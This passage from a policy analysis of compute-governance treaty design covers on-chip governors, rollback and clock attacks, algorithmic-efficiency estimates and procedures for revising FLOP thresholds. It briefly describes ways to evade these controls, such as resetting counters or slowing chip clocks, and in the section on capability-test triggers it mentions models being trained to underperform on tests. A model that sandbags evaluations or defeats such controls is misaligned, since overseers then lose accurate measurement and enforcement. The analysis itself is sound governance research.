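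These protections can also stop honest owners. Hartono and colleagues explain that if a program crashes after saving its record but before raising the counter, the two values disagree and the program can't restart. Chu and colleagues therefore distinguish between detecting a rollback and recovering from one. A system that can only detect a rollback has to shut down, because it no longer has the right record. Their system keeps copies of the disk on other machines so that it can continue running, with at most 19% overhead in all but one of their main tests. Detection may be enough for a certification policy, but a blocking policy also needs recovery, because otherwise a badly timed power cut could disable a lawful data centre.

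Moving the counter to other machines avoids the wear. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) has several processors keep counters for one another, so that an attacker would have to reset all of them. Under a treaty, the suspected state may own every processor in the building and could reset them together, so some of the counters would have to be abroad or under inspectors' control.

Cloud computing has the same need. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) note in *CVM-Store* that confidential virtual machines, which protect a customer's work from the cloud company, still have no local counter for this purpose. Their system instead updates an external service every 1 to 281 milliseconds, depending on the settings. The service must verify which machine is making the request, or an attacker could attach a valid counter to the wrong machine.

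When a chip is replaced, its count must be transferred to the new chip. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) does this with an offset. If the old counter stood at 700, the new one starts at zero and the software adds 700 to the new counter's value. The old device has to stop at the same moment, or the owner will have two devices with the same remaining allowance.

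Most repairs would probably be replacements, since Petrie and Aarne prefer that nobody reopen a sealed enclosure. A chip that fails suddenly can't sign its final count. The states could treat the time since its last report like unexplained chip-hours and assume the chip ran at its maximum, about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day for an H100.

### Can the chip trust its clock?

Monthly quotas and import delays also depend on the date. In *TriHaRd*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) explain that processors such as those with SGX get the time from outside their protected area, where the machine's owner can interfere with it. They cite a finding that an attacker can misconfigure a TPM so that its clock runs up to 32.5% fast or slow. With a clock running 32.5% fast, a three-month delay would end after 69 days.

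In this system, machines compare their clocks with one another and with an outside time server, and a machine whose clock doesn't match can't issue timestamps. The permitted drift is 15 microseconds per second, or about two minutes in three months. But the design assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines, which is false when the attacker is a state that controls all of the machines in its own data centre.

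Quotas and import delays do not require a trustworthy local clock. To cheat on either, the owner needs the governor's calendar to run ahead of the real date. The governor can prevent this by advancing its calendar only when it receives a signed timestamp from outside, if the signers never sign a future date. Withholding the timestamps only makes the owner wait longer.

Expiry dates have the opposite problem, because a cheater benefits if the chip's date falls behind the real one. The cheater could cause this by delaying the timestamps sent to the chip. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, says that protected network connections secure the contents of messages but don't stop the surrounding software from delaying them. A policy that expires therefore needs a reliable clock inside the enclosure.

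### When the count is too high or too low

The log includes all work that could have influenced a result, even if it didn't. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a developer plans a run of 9.5 × 10^25. If the chips have already used 6 × 10^24 FLOP on an unrelated weather forecast since their last restart, the governors will halt a lawful run when it is 99% complete. Even one small message from one job to another adds all of the sender's past computation to the receiver's log.

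Operators could avoid most of these errors by restarting chips between jobs and keeping the jobs on separate networks. The governor could also show the developer the running total, block incoming data that would push the total over the cap, and let the developer save the model before a halt.

The count can also be too low. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it may miss work on messages that no chip sends, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning examples for training. If 64 chips each attempt a problem and only the successful one sends its answer, the log leaves out the other 63 attempts.

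Abandoned training runs are lost from the log in the same way. A developer who tries 40 combinations of settings can type the best one into a new run. The log for the resulting model will omit the FLOP spent on the search, although the MIRI draft might count all of it. Scher and Thiergart's proposed compute accounting would include the search because it covers every hour the chips were running.

### Which limits could come first?

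Limits on the size of a group of chips and on its outside links look like the best candidates for a first deployment, if they are built into the data centre. Ansari rates external limits on cluster size as near-term, ahead of on-chip FLOP counting, but rates on-chip limits on networking as speculative. Scher and Thiergart think their groups of 128 chips with slow outside links would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not to anyone's code.

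Petrie estimated that chip quotas could also be developed quickly, with a robust firmware version in about six months. They would help a regulator stop smuggled chips from working, but they wouldn't limit the size of a model.

A stateless cap is a weaker substitute for a count when the treaty's threshold is lower. At the rate used above, 128 H100s would need 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, two and a half years to reach 10^25, and three months to reach 10^24, the limit in the MIRI draft. With a threshold that low, the groups would have to be much smaller, or the states would need a count.

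The speed limit on the slow links also has to be very low. Ansari describes a proposal, which arose from a US government request for comment, to hold traffic outside an approved group below 1 GB/s. A link at that speed can carry a 140-gigabyte model in 140 seconds. At 1 MB/s the transfer would take 39 hours, but the link could still carry about 250,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, enough for a large text service but not for much video. Even a 1 MB/s limit might not stop a patient developer from training a model over such links. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and nobody has published an analysis of which bandwidth would prevent frontier training without harming other large-scale computing.

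States that chose only stateless caps could show that their clusters were small, but they could not certify how much computation a particular model had taken. After a suspected breach, there would be no log to examine. The caps would also restrict scientific simulations that need thousands of closely linked chips, while a cap on total training FLOP would not, because these simulations train no model.

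The states could reduce these losses later by first introducing the running count under a certification policy, while the physical limits block runs. If the count were too high, a developer would then lose a certificate instead of a nearly finished run, and the states could measure how often the count was wrong before using it to block runs.

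## What does a fixed compute threshold mean as algorithms improve?

Even if governors counted every operation correctly, a fixed limit would gradually weaken. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so 10^24 FLOP will probably produce a better model in 2029 than it does today.

Researchers describe algorithmic improvement in terms of effective compute, which Anson Ho defines in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If new methods need a third of the operations to reach the same result, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

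Let $C$ be the actual computation, $g$ the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and $t$ the number of years since the treaty took effect. Effective compute is then $E = C g^t$. To keep the best permitted model at the same capability, the states must hold $E$ at the original threshold $T_0$. The threshold in force, $T(t)$, therefore has to satisfy $T(t)\,g^t = T_0$, which gives

$$T(t) = \frac{T_0}{g^{t}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t = \frac{\ln(T_0/T)}{\ln g}$$

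The MIRI draft sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to match a model trained at that threshold falls to 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years, or after 1.1 years if efficiency grows 60× a year. The draft only starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, which the largest unmonitored clusters can reach in about a week. Once 10^22 FLOP is enough to match the original threshold, someone could use unmonitored chips to train a model as capable as those the treaty originally banned.

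*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 10× a year, from 1.5× for better hardware, 2.5× for higher spending and 3× for better algorithms. A cap on FLOP stops better hardware and higher spending from making a run larger than the cap, but algorithms can keep improving.

### Why do the estimates range from 3× to 60×?

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical formula to the size, training data, performance and date of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance in pre-training (the initial stage of training) halved every 8.4 months. That is 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The original 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 1.8× to 6.3× a year, but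 a recalculation with newer data widened it to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

*The Closing Window* cites estimates of up to 60× a year. That figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, Scher took the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. In the median line, the compute needed fell by 16× a year, while an average with subjective weights gave 60×. The 60× figure isn't Scher's best guess for the following year, which was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

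Estimates of this kind depend on very few models. Ho cites GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240-million-fold. Developers also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on other tasks.

Most other estimates are between these two. A 2025 analysis by Ho and other colleagues gave 6× a year by its main method and 20× by another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6×. After reviewing the literature, Ho guesses 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

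Experiments that retrain models under controlled conditions give lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed known improvements from small models to measure what each contributed, and could account for efficiency gains of 2.1× a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used a public contest in which programmers train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Efficiency rose by about 1.6× a year with the training data and model size held constant.

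| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time for 10^24 to fall to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Models the size of GPT-2, fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | 9.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly model design and scaling methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2.6 years |
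| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2 years |
| Scher's median | Training and post-training, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 years |
| Scher's weighted average | The same | 60× | 1.1 years |

The rows differ partly because they measure different things. The low figures leave out better data and post-training, which developers bound by a treaty could still improve. For a treaty, what matters most is how fast others can match an existing capability, which Scher tried to measure. A planner might reasonably use 10× and check whether the treaty would still work at 60×.

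### Do small runs gain as much as large ones?

The formula assumes that a new method helps a small run as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, the design that preceded them. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that the advantage would grow to about 350 times at the computing budgets of 2023.

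They therefore replace the single factor with a function. If the old method uses compute $C$, the new one needs only $C/f(C)$ for the same performance. The threshold that holds capability constant becomes

$$T_{\text{new}} = \frac{T_0}{f(T_0)}$$

If $f$ is the same at every scale, this is the earlier formula with $f = g^t$. If $f$ grows with scale, a low threshold has to fall more slowly than a high one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360× between 2012 and 2023 for runs of around 10^22 FLOP, but perhaps only 20× for runs of 10^16 FLOP.

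Two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88% of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a single invention can look like a steady flow of new ones if its advantage grows with developers' computing budgets.

A treaty body would find it difficult to measure $g$, the annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, because the result depends on which model design serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, so that growth rate is zero. If officials projected the 63% figure forward, they would cut the compute limit by almost 40% every year, even if nobody had found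 a better method. The treaty would therefore have to name the reference design.

Ho points out that the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to about 10^23. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

If efficiency depends on scale, a cap on training would slow the drift. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a capped developer would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used in two leading open models. About half could have been developed on eight H100s, or with no more total computation than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Barnett concludes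 that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That may be too pessimistic, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each improvement. Failed attempts and later large-scale tests would add to the total. The computation used to develop new methods was also growing about 2.5× a year, so a cap might affect future research more than it would have affected past research. Nearly all the historical data come from years when developers were rapidly increasing their computing budgets, so the data are a poor guide to $g$ under a treaty that stops that growth.

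### Is progress speeding up?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the evaluation organisation METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic, a leading AI company. The study found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included.

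METR measured the pace of improvement, not $g$, but its finding could be used to estimate $g$ roughly. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute had been growing 12× a year, 4× from larger runs and 3× from better methods. Doubling the pace of capability improvement would square the annual growth in effective compute, to 144×. If runs still grow 4× a year, better methods must supply 36×. The compute needed to match a 10^24 run would then fall to 10^22 in 1.3 years instead of 4.2. If methods had been contributing only 1.4× a year, the lower figure, they would now supply about 8× and the fall would take 2.2 years.

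A treaty body would struggle to learn the true figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers. Officials setting a threshold would need similar evidence from every leading company, including those in rival states.

$g$ also varies between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports differences of up to 61× in the compute that developers need to reach the same capability. At 3× a year, that is almost four years of algorithmic progress. Two states could therefore obey the same FLOP limit and end up with models of very different capability.

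### What does the single number leave out?

The formula describes smooth progress, but some gains arrive suddenly. A commonly quoted estimate of the transformer's efficiency gain is 7.2×. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77× at the computing budgets of 2017, and cite other estimates between 20× and 60×. At 3× a year, a gain of 7.2× equals 1.8 years of progress, and a gain of 77× equals almost four. With a 77× gain, a ban at 10^24 would have to drop to about 1.3 × 10^22 as soon as developers adopted the new design to stay equally strict.

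A training limit also doesn't count the computation used to run a finished model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a 10× gain in pre-training compute, though the models cost more to run. The same trained model can therefore become more capable without adding to its training total. *The Closing Window* suggests that dangerous amounts of this extra computation may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That protection would weaken as models become more efficient to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts this improvement at about 3× a year for open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

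Distillation lets developers copy an existing model's capabilities with a much smaller training budget. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training budget. Under a ban, a developer couldn't legally train a new teacher above the limit, but could still distill the large models that already exist. Ho adds that distillation doesn't give access to capabilities beyond those of the largest model already trained. It is therefore a bigger problem for a treaty meant to reduce capabilities than for one meant to stop them from rising.

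Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be less than 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of a fine-tuning run of that size but would not ban it for its size alone, because the draft's post-training limit is 10^23 FLOP.

### How do the proposed thresholds compare?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four set no numerical threshold, and the other four set bans ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would take 6.3 years to reach 10^24, where the strictest proposal starts, if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, or 1.7 years if it fell by a factor of 60.

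The table shows how many H100s it would take to break each ban in 120 days, assuming the same 10^15 FLOP/s per chip as before. The facility descriptions follow Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

| Proposal | Ban | H100s needed for 120 days | What the facility looks like from outside | Time until the ban must reach 10^22, at 3× and at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | About 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling | 4.2 and 1.1 years |
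| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | About 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 6.3 and 1.7 years |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | About 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 10.5 and 2.8 years |

A strict ban therefore starts with the hardest detection problem. Each time the threshold falls by a factor of ten, inspectors have to look for groups of chips a tenth as large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. Monitoring the declared chips also gets more expensive as more people become able to break the rules.

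The two proposals with a ban at 10^27 FLOP set different limits on cluster speed. Miotti and colleagues ban clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s, so the largest legal cluster would need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's maximum is 10^20 FLOP/s, at which a cluster would need about four months. The lower speed limit would give inspectors much more time to notice a forbidden run. Miotti and colleagues also regulate later modifications to a model by whether they increase its capabilities, without any FLOP figure. This avoids the drift of a fixed compute threshold, but no governor could apply the rule without a reliable test of capability.

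### Is compute a good enough proxy for risk?

Critics of compute thresholds include Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst. Ansari quotes Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" and considers the link between compute and risk too uncertain and changeable for them. Ansari also cites Puri, who found that models well below current thresholds can pose significant risks. Puri says that simply lowering the thresholds to catch these models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

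Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law article Heim wrote with Pistillo, Van Arsdale and one other colleague, concedes that compute is an imprecise measure of harm but defends its use on practical grounds. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, others can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares small companies and universities. A model that crosses the threshold would undergo closer scrutiny, and regulators would need a way to update the threshold.

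This is a good defence of a threshold that triggers an evaluation. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the evaluators clear it and the developer loses some time. It is a weaker defence of a policy in which the governor refuses every run above the threshold, because no evaluation follows. In the MIRI draft, it supports the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP better than the ban at 10^24. The ban depends on a wide margin between 10^24 FLOP and the compute a dangerous model would need.

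The size of that margin is unknown, but one can estimate a minimum. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and *The Closing Window* assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. If that assumption is correct and a dangerous model built with the same methods would need more computation than those runs, the margin is at least a factor of 100. By the formula, it would last at least 4.2 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and at least 1.1 years at 60×.

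### Is it enough to govern a moving frontier?

FlexHEG's designers also reply to the critics that it is enough to govern the most capable models at any given time. Anyone can use a better algorithm, but a developer with more chips can usually get more out of it. The rules would then follow the largest training runs and stop applying to older capabilities as these came to require little compute.

The most advanced models will probably continue to need large clusters, which are the easiest to find and monitor. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* provides some evidence for this. It finds that advances at the frontier came mainly from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, while shared algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of 7.5. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier.

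Governing the frontier would suit a treaty meant to give governments early warning. Suppose the leading developers use 100 times as much computation as an unmonitored group can. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, the group would match today's leading models in about four years, and governments could use that time to repair vulnerable software or strengthen biosecurity. At 60× a year, they would have just over a year.

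A compute threshold that follows the frontier doesn't suit a treaty that sets an absolute ceiling on capability. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, whether they are at the frontier or four years behind it. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5× a year, so a threshold that follows the frontier has to rise. Ansari, for example, reports a recommendation to raise the EU AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that holds capability constant has to fall instead as algorithms improve.

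If the frontier threshold and the ceiling both started at 10^26 FLOP, after three years the frontier threshold would have risen to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP. The ceiling would have fallen to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year, or to 10^23 FLOP if it grew 10× a year. A model could therefore be far above the ceiling and still be too small for the frontier rule to cover.

The threshold also can't be lowered indefinitely. One H100 can perform 10^21 FLOP in 12 days, so a ban at that level would affect individual researchers and small companies. A threshold that starts at 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^21 in 6.3 years if it were lowered by 3× a year, in three years at 10×, or in 1.7 years at 60×.

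States would have to slow algorithmic progress to make a ceiling last longer. *The Closing Window* argues that some limits on AI research would probably be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. It suggests that officials could track and interview the relatively small number of leading researchers. It also notes that secret state programmes would be hard to rule out, and that AI systems able to do the research would make such limits far less effective. A governor could block a training run that used a forbidden method if it could detect the method, but it couldn't stop people from inventing such methods.

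## How can a threshold be revised without renegotiating the treaty?

To amend a treaty, the parties usually have to negotiate a new text and ratify it at home, which can take years. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then one year after a limit of 10^24 FLOP is set, developers can stay within it and train a model that would originally have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Negotiators can avoid the delay of an amendment by agreeing in advance on how the limit may change. The table compares four ways to do this.

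| Design | Who decides | How fast it acts | How somebody could game it | What the chip must receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule of reductions | The negotiators, once | On the date in the schedule | Slow down the chip's clock, or start runs just before a drop | A trustworthy date |
| Number adjustable within bounds | A smaller group of signers | Days, plus the time chips take to install it | Go straight to the edge of the range, or change a definition instead | A signed number, which the chip checks against the range |
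| Technical body with delegated power | Officials, subject to a veto | The same | Delay the installation, or put pressure on the officials | A signed number, with an expiry date if the change is temporary |
| Trigger tied to capability tests | Whoever chooses and runs the tests | Only after somebody has trained a model that meets the trigger | Underperform on purpose, or train for the test | A signed test result, or the new number |

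### A schedule written into the policy

A policy could divide the cap by three every year. The governor would calculate the current cap from the date, so nobody would have to approve each cut. Like policies that expire, this requires a reliable clock inside the enclosure, because a slow clock would delay the cuts and benefit a cheater.

The main weakness of a schedule is that the negotiators have to guess the rate of progress. After three years, the cap would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If efficiency had grown 10× a year, the best permitted model would have 37 times the effective compute that the treaty originally allowed. If it had grown only 1.6× a year, the cap would be 6.6 times stricter than intended. The other limits in the MIRI draft would need schedules too, because the falling ban would otherwise reach the fixed monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years.

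Pistillo and colleagues discuss a proposal to index the limit instead, as governments do when they adjust payments for inflation. For example, a law could set the limit at 10^25 FLOP of "2023-level effective compute". The limit would then follow actual progress, but somebody would have to calculate the index, and there is no agreed method.

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, lowered its limit on sulphur in fuel on a schedule. In October 2008, governments agreed to cut the global limit from 4.5% to 3.5% in January 2012 and to 0.5% in January 2020. They also required a review of whether refiners could supply enough low-sulphur fuel, with the last step moving to 2025 if they could not. The review finished early, and in October 2016 governments confirmed the 2020 date. An AI treaty could likewise schedule a measurement of efficiency gains before each large cut to a threshold.

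MARPOL's 2008 sulphur schedule did not need ratification because the treaty uses tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt a change to an annex, and they set a period of at least ten months for objections. The change fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the period ends, except for the parties that objected. The sulphur schedule entered into force on 1 July 2010, almost 21 months after its adoption.

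SOLAS, the convention on safety at sea, has used a similar procedure since 1974, because too few states had accepted amendments to its predecessor. States normally have two years to object, and never less than one.

The opt-out would work badly for AI. If the United States or China opted out of a lower compute cap, the other would probably refuse to apply it alone. Shipping is different because a ship from a state that objects still has to visit ports in states that accepted the rule, and those states can inspect it.

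### A number that can move within bounds

The treaty could instead fix a range, say from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, and let a smaller group of signers choose a number inside it. The governor can enforce the range by rejecting any signed cap outside it. Checking a number against two bounds is easy, although Aarne and Petrie consider rules about future rules technically challenging in general.

A range that spans a factor of ten runs out after about two years if efficiency grows 3× a year, after one year at 10×, and after seven months at 60×. A wider range lasts longer but gives the signers more power. The treaty could also limit each change, for instance to a factor of two every six months, so that nobody could move the threshold from one end of the range to the other at once.

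Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can adjust how much of a listed chemical they may produce or consume, or the factor that converts a tonne of it into ozone damage. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which states must ratify.

The parties receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before they meet. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after the official notification, and a party that disagrees can avoid it only by leaving the treaty.

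The parties used both procedures at one meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. An adjustment moved the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1 January 1996, with limited exceptions, and took effect for all parties on 22 September 1993. An amendment added a related group of chemicals, HCFCs, and entered into force on 14 June 1994, but only for the states that had ratified it.

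The double majority could suit a treaty between two blocs, because neither bloc could outvote the other, although a majority within each bloc could still outvote that bloc's other members. A compute treaty that bounds the cap also needs to bound the table of conversion factors for number formats. Otherwise, officials could halve the weight of an 8-bit operation and so double the size of the largest legal 8-bit run.

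### A technical body with delegated power

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies mostly on delegation. A Director-General heads the technical body, and an Executive Council oversees it. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China. It appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them at any time.

The technical body ordinarily proposes changes to definitions and safeguards through the Director-General, and any Council member can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of a monitored cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either country can block that approval.

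The draft sets no deadline for a veto in the ordinary procedure and does not specify whether silence counts as consent. If silence does count, an ordinary change is easier to keep than an urgent one, which needs positive approval after thirty days. The draft also doesn't limit the size of an urgent change or prevent the Director-General from issuing the same one again on day 31. Negotiators could limit the size of each urgent change and require new evidence before one is reissued.

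Other changes are slower. An amendment to the main articles needs consensus in the Council. Parties outside the Council can recommend amendments but cannot vote on them. All parties attend a review conference every three years.

A thirty-day cut may lapse before some chips apply it if, as in the flexHEG example, each policy lasts three months. An owner who had installed the old policy just before an urgent cut could keep using it until well after the cut had lapsed. To prevent this, policies would have to expire every week or so, or each governor would have to obtain a recently signed cap before allowing a large job. The temporary cut would also need its own expiry date, and an owner could end the cut early by making the chip's clock run fast.

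Changing the size at which a cluster must be monitored takes even longer, because owners may have to move hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might need to fall from 16 H100s to 8. Their draft gives states 120 days to bring the first clusters into declared facilities, so a cut that expires after 30 days could end before owners had moved any servers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives officials a role in technical changes to its annexes, but allows more time for objections. The Director-General of its implementing organisation has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the organisation's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If the Council recommends approval and no party objects within another 90 days, the change passes. If any party objects, the conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.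 An approved change normally binds all parties after 180 days, and none can opt out.

In October 2018, seven months after the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok-type agents to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. After an objection, the proposal went to the conference, which approved it and a Russian proposal on 27 November 2019. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal. In that time, algorithms whose efficiency triples every year would have become about six times more efficient.

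### Has the EU changed its threshold?

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by delegated act when this is necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example after algorithmic improvements. A delegated act changes part of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. An objection from either blocks the act, but no single member state can veto it or opt out.

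As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have used this power to change the threshold. The text of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, although legislators amended other parts of the law that year. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

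The EU case suggests that a quick procedure does not guarantee a quick decision. A fixed review date might help. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey in which American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". They also describe interim rules, which an agency can issue before inviting public comment. These rules resemble the Director-General's urgent power, but they do not expire automatically after thirty days.

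### A trigger tied to capability tests

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using a broad set of capability tests to recalibrate the compute threshold. Officials would lower the threshold when a new model used less compute to match an earlier model's performance. Because the tests are imprecise, officials would also leave a substantial safety margin.

This could be written as a formula. Let $T_0$ be the original threshold, $C_{\text{ref}}$ the computation behind a reference model, $C_{\text{new}}$ the least computation with which any model has since matched its score, and $m$ the safety margin. The new threshold is then

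$$T = \frac{T_0}{m} \times \frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Suppose the original threshold and the reference model are both at 10^24 FLOP. If a new model gets the same score as the reference model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP and the margin is 2, the threshold falls to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula starts from the original threshold each time because applying the margin to the latest threshold would halve it at every revision, even without progress.

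Developers who want a high limit could train their models to do badly on the tests, or keep their most efficient methods out of the models they submit. Training on the test questions instead exaggerates progress and lowers the limit too far. Pistillo and colleagues add that evaluators' choice of methods can influence the result, and that developers can reliably find out a model's capabilities only after training it. The trigger therefore always comes late, after at least one model with the improved efficiency exists.

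Under the MIRI draft, the technical body tests models trained within the limits, and the results help determine whether the thresholds need to change. But runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, so the tests might not reveal a much more efficient method if someone discovered one outside the approved list.

A governor could apply the formula by itself after receiving a signed test result. This would save time, but one faulty test would change the limit on every chip. It seems safer to have officials confirm the new number and to keep it within an agreed range.

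### Why tightening is harder than loosening

Owners have a reason to install a looser limit at once and a stricter one as late as possible. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could secretly delay a stricter update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rule. A stricter limit binds everyone only once the last old policy has expired. A looser limit doesn't cause this problem, because a chip that still has the old policy is just more restricted than it needs to be.

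For this reason, it is relatively easy to build a system whose rules can only become more permissive. The treaty starts with a very strict limit, and owners can install later, looser versions if they want them. Aarne and Petrie think this could suit the aftermath of a major AI incident, when governments might ban all large workloads and then add exceptions for those known to be safe. But nobody could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or force owners to install security patches.

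If a limit is too strict for six months, developers lose time and money, but if it is too loose, somebody may train a dangerous model, and restoring the old limit won't remove it. This is a reason to let officials tighten a limit quickly but temporarily, and to require broad agreement to loosen one.

The MIRI draft requires the consent of both Council members for any lasting change. Scher and colleagues say this protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. However, an unchanged cap becomes looser in practice as efficiency improves, so either country could relax the treaty by vetoing every cut. Under a schedule of automatic cuts, the cap keeps falling unless both countries agree to stop it. The best combination may be a scheduled decline at a cautious rate, with additional urgent cuts for sudden advances.

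Some limits can't be changed by updating the chips. Aarne and Petrie note that no software update can stop a country with its own chip factories from making powerful chips without governors. Governments would therefore need to keep negotiating the threshold above which chips must have a governor.

### What happens to a run already under way?

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP on 1 January and falls by 24% every quarter, so that after a year it is a third of its original level. On 1 March, a developer starts a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP on about 87 H100s. The chips perform 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP a day, so the run should finish after 120 days, on 29 June. On 1 April, the cap drops to 7.6 × 10^23. The run has used only 2.3 × 10^23 by then, but its planned total is now illegal.

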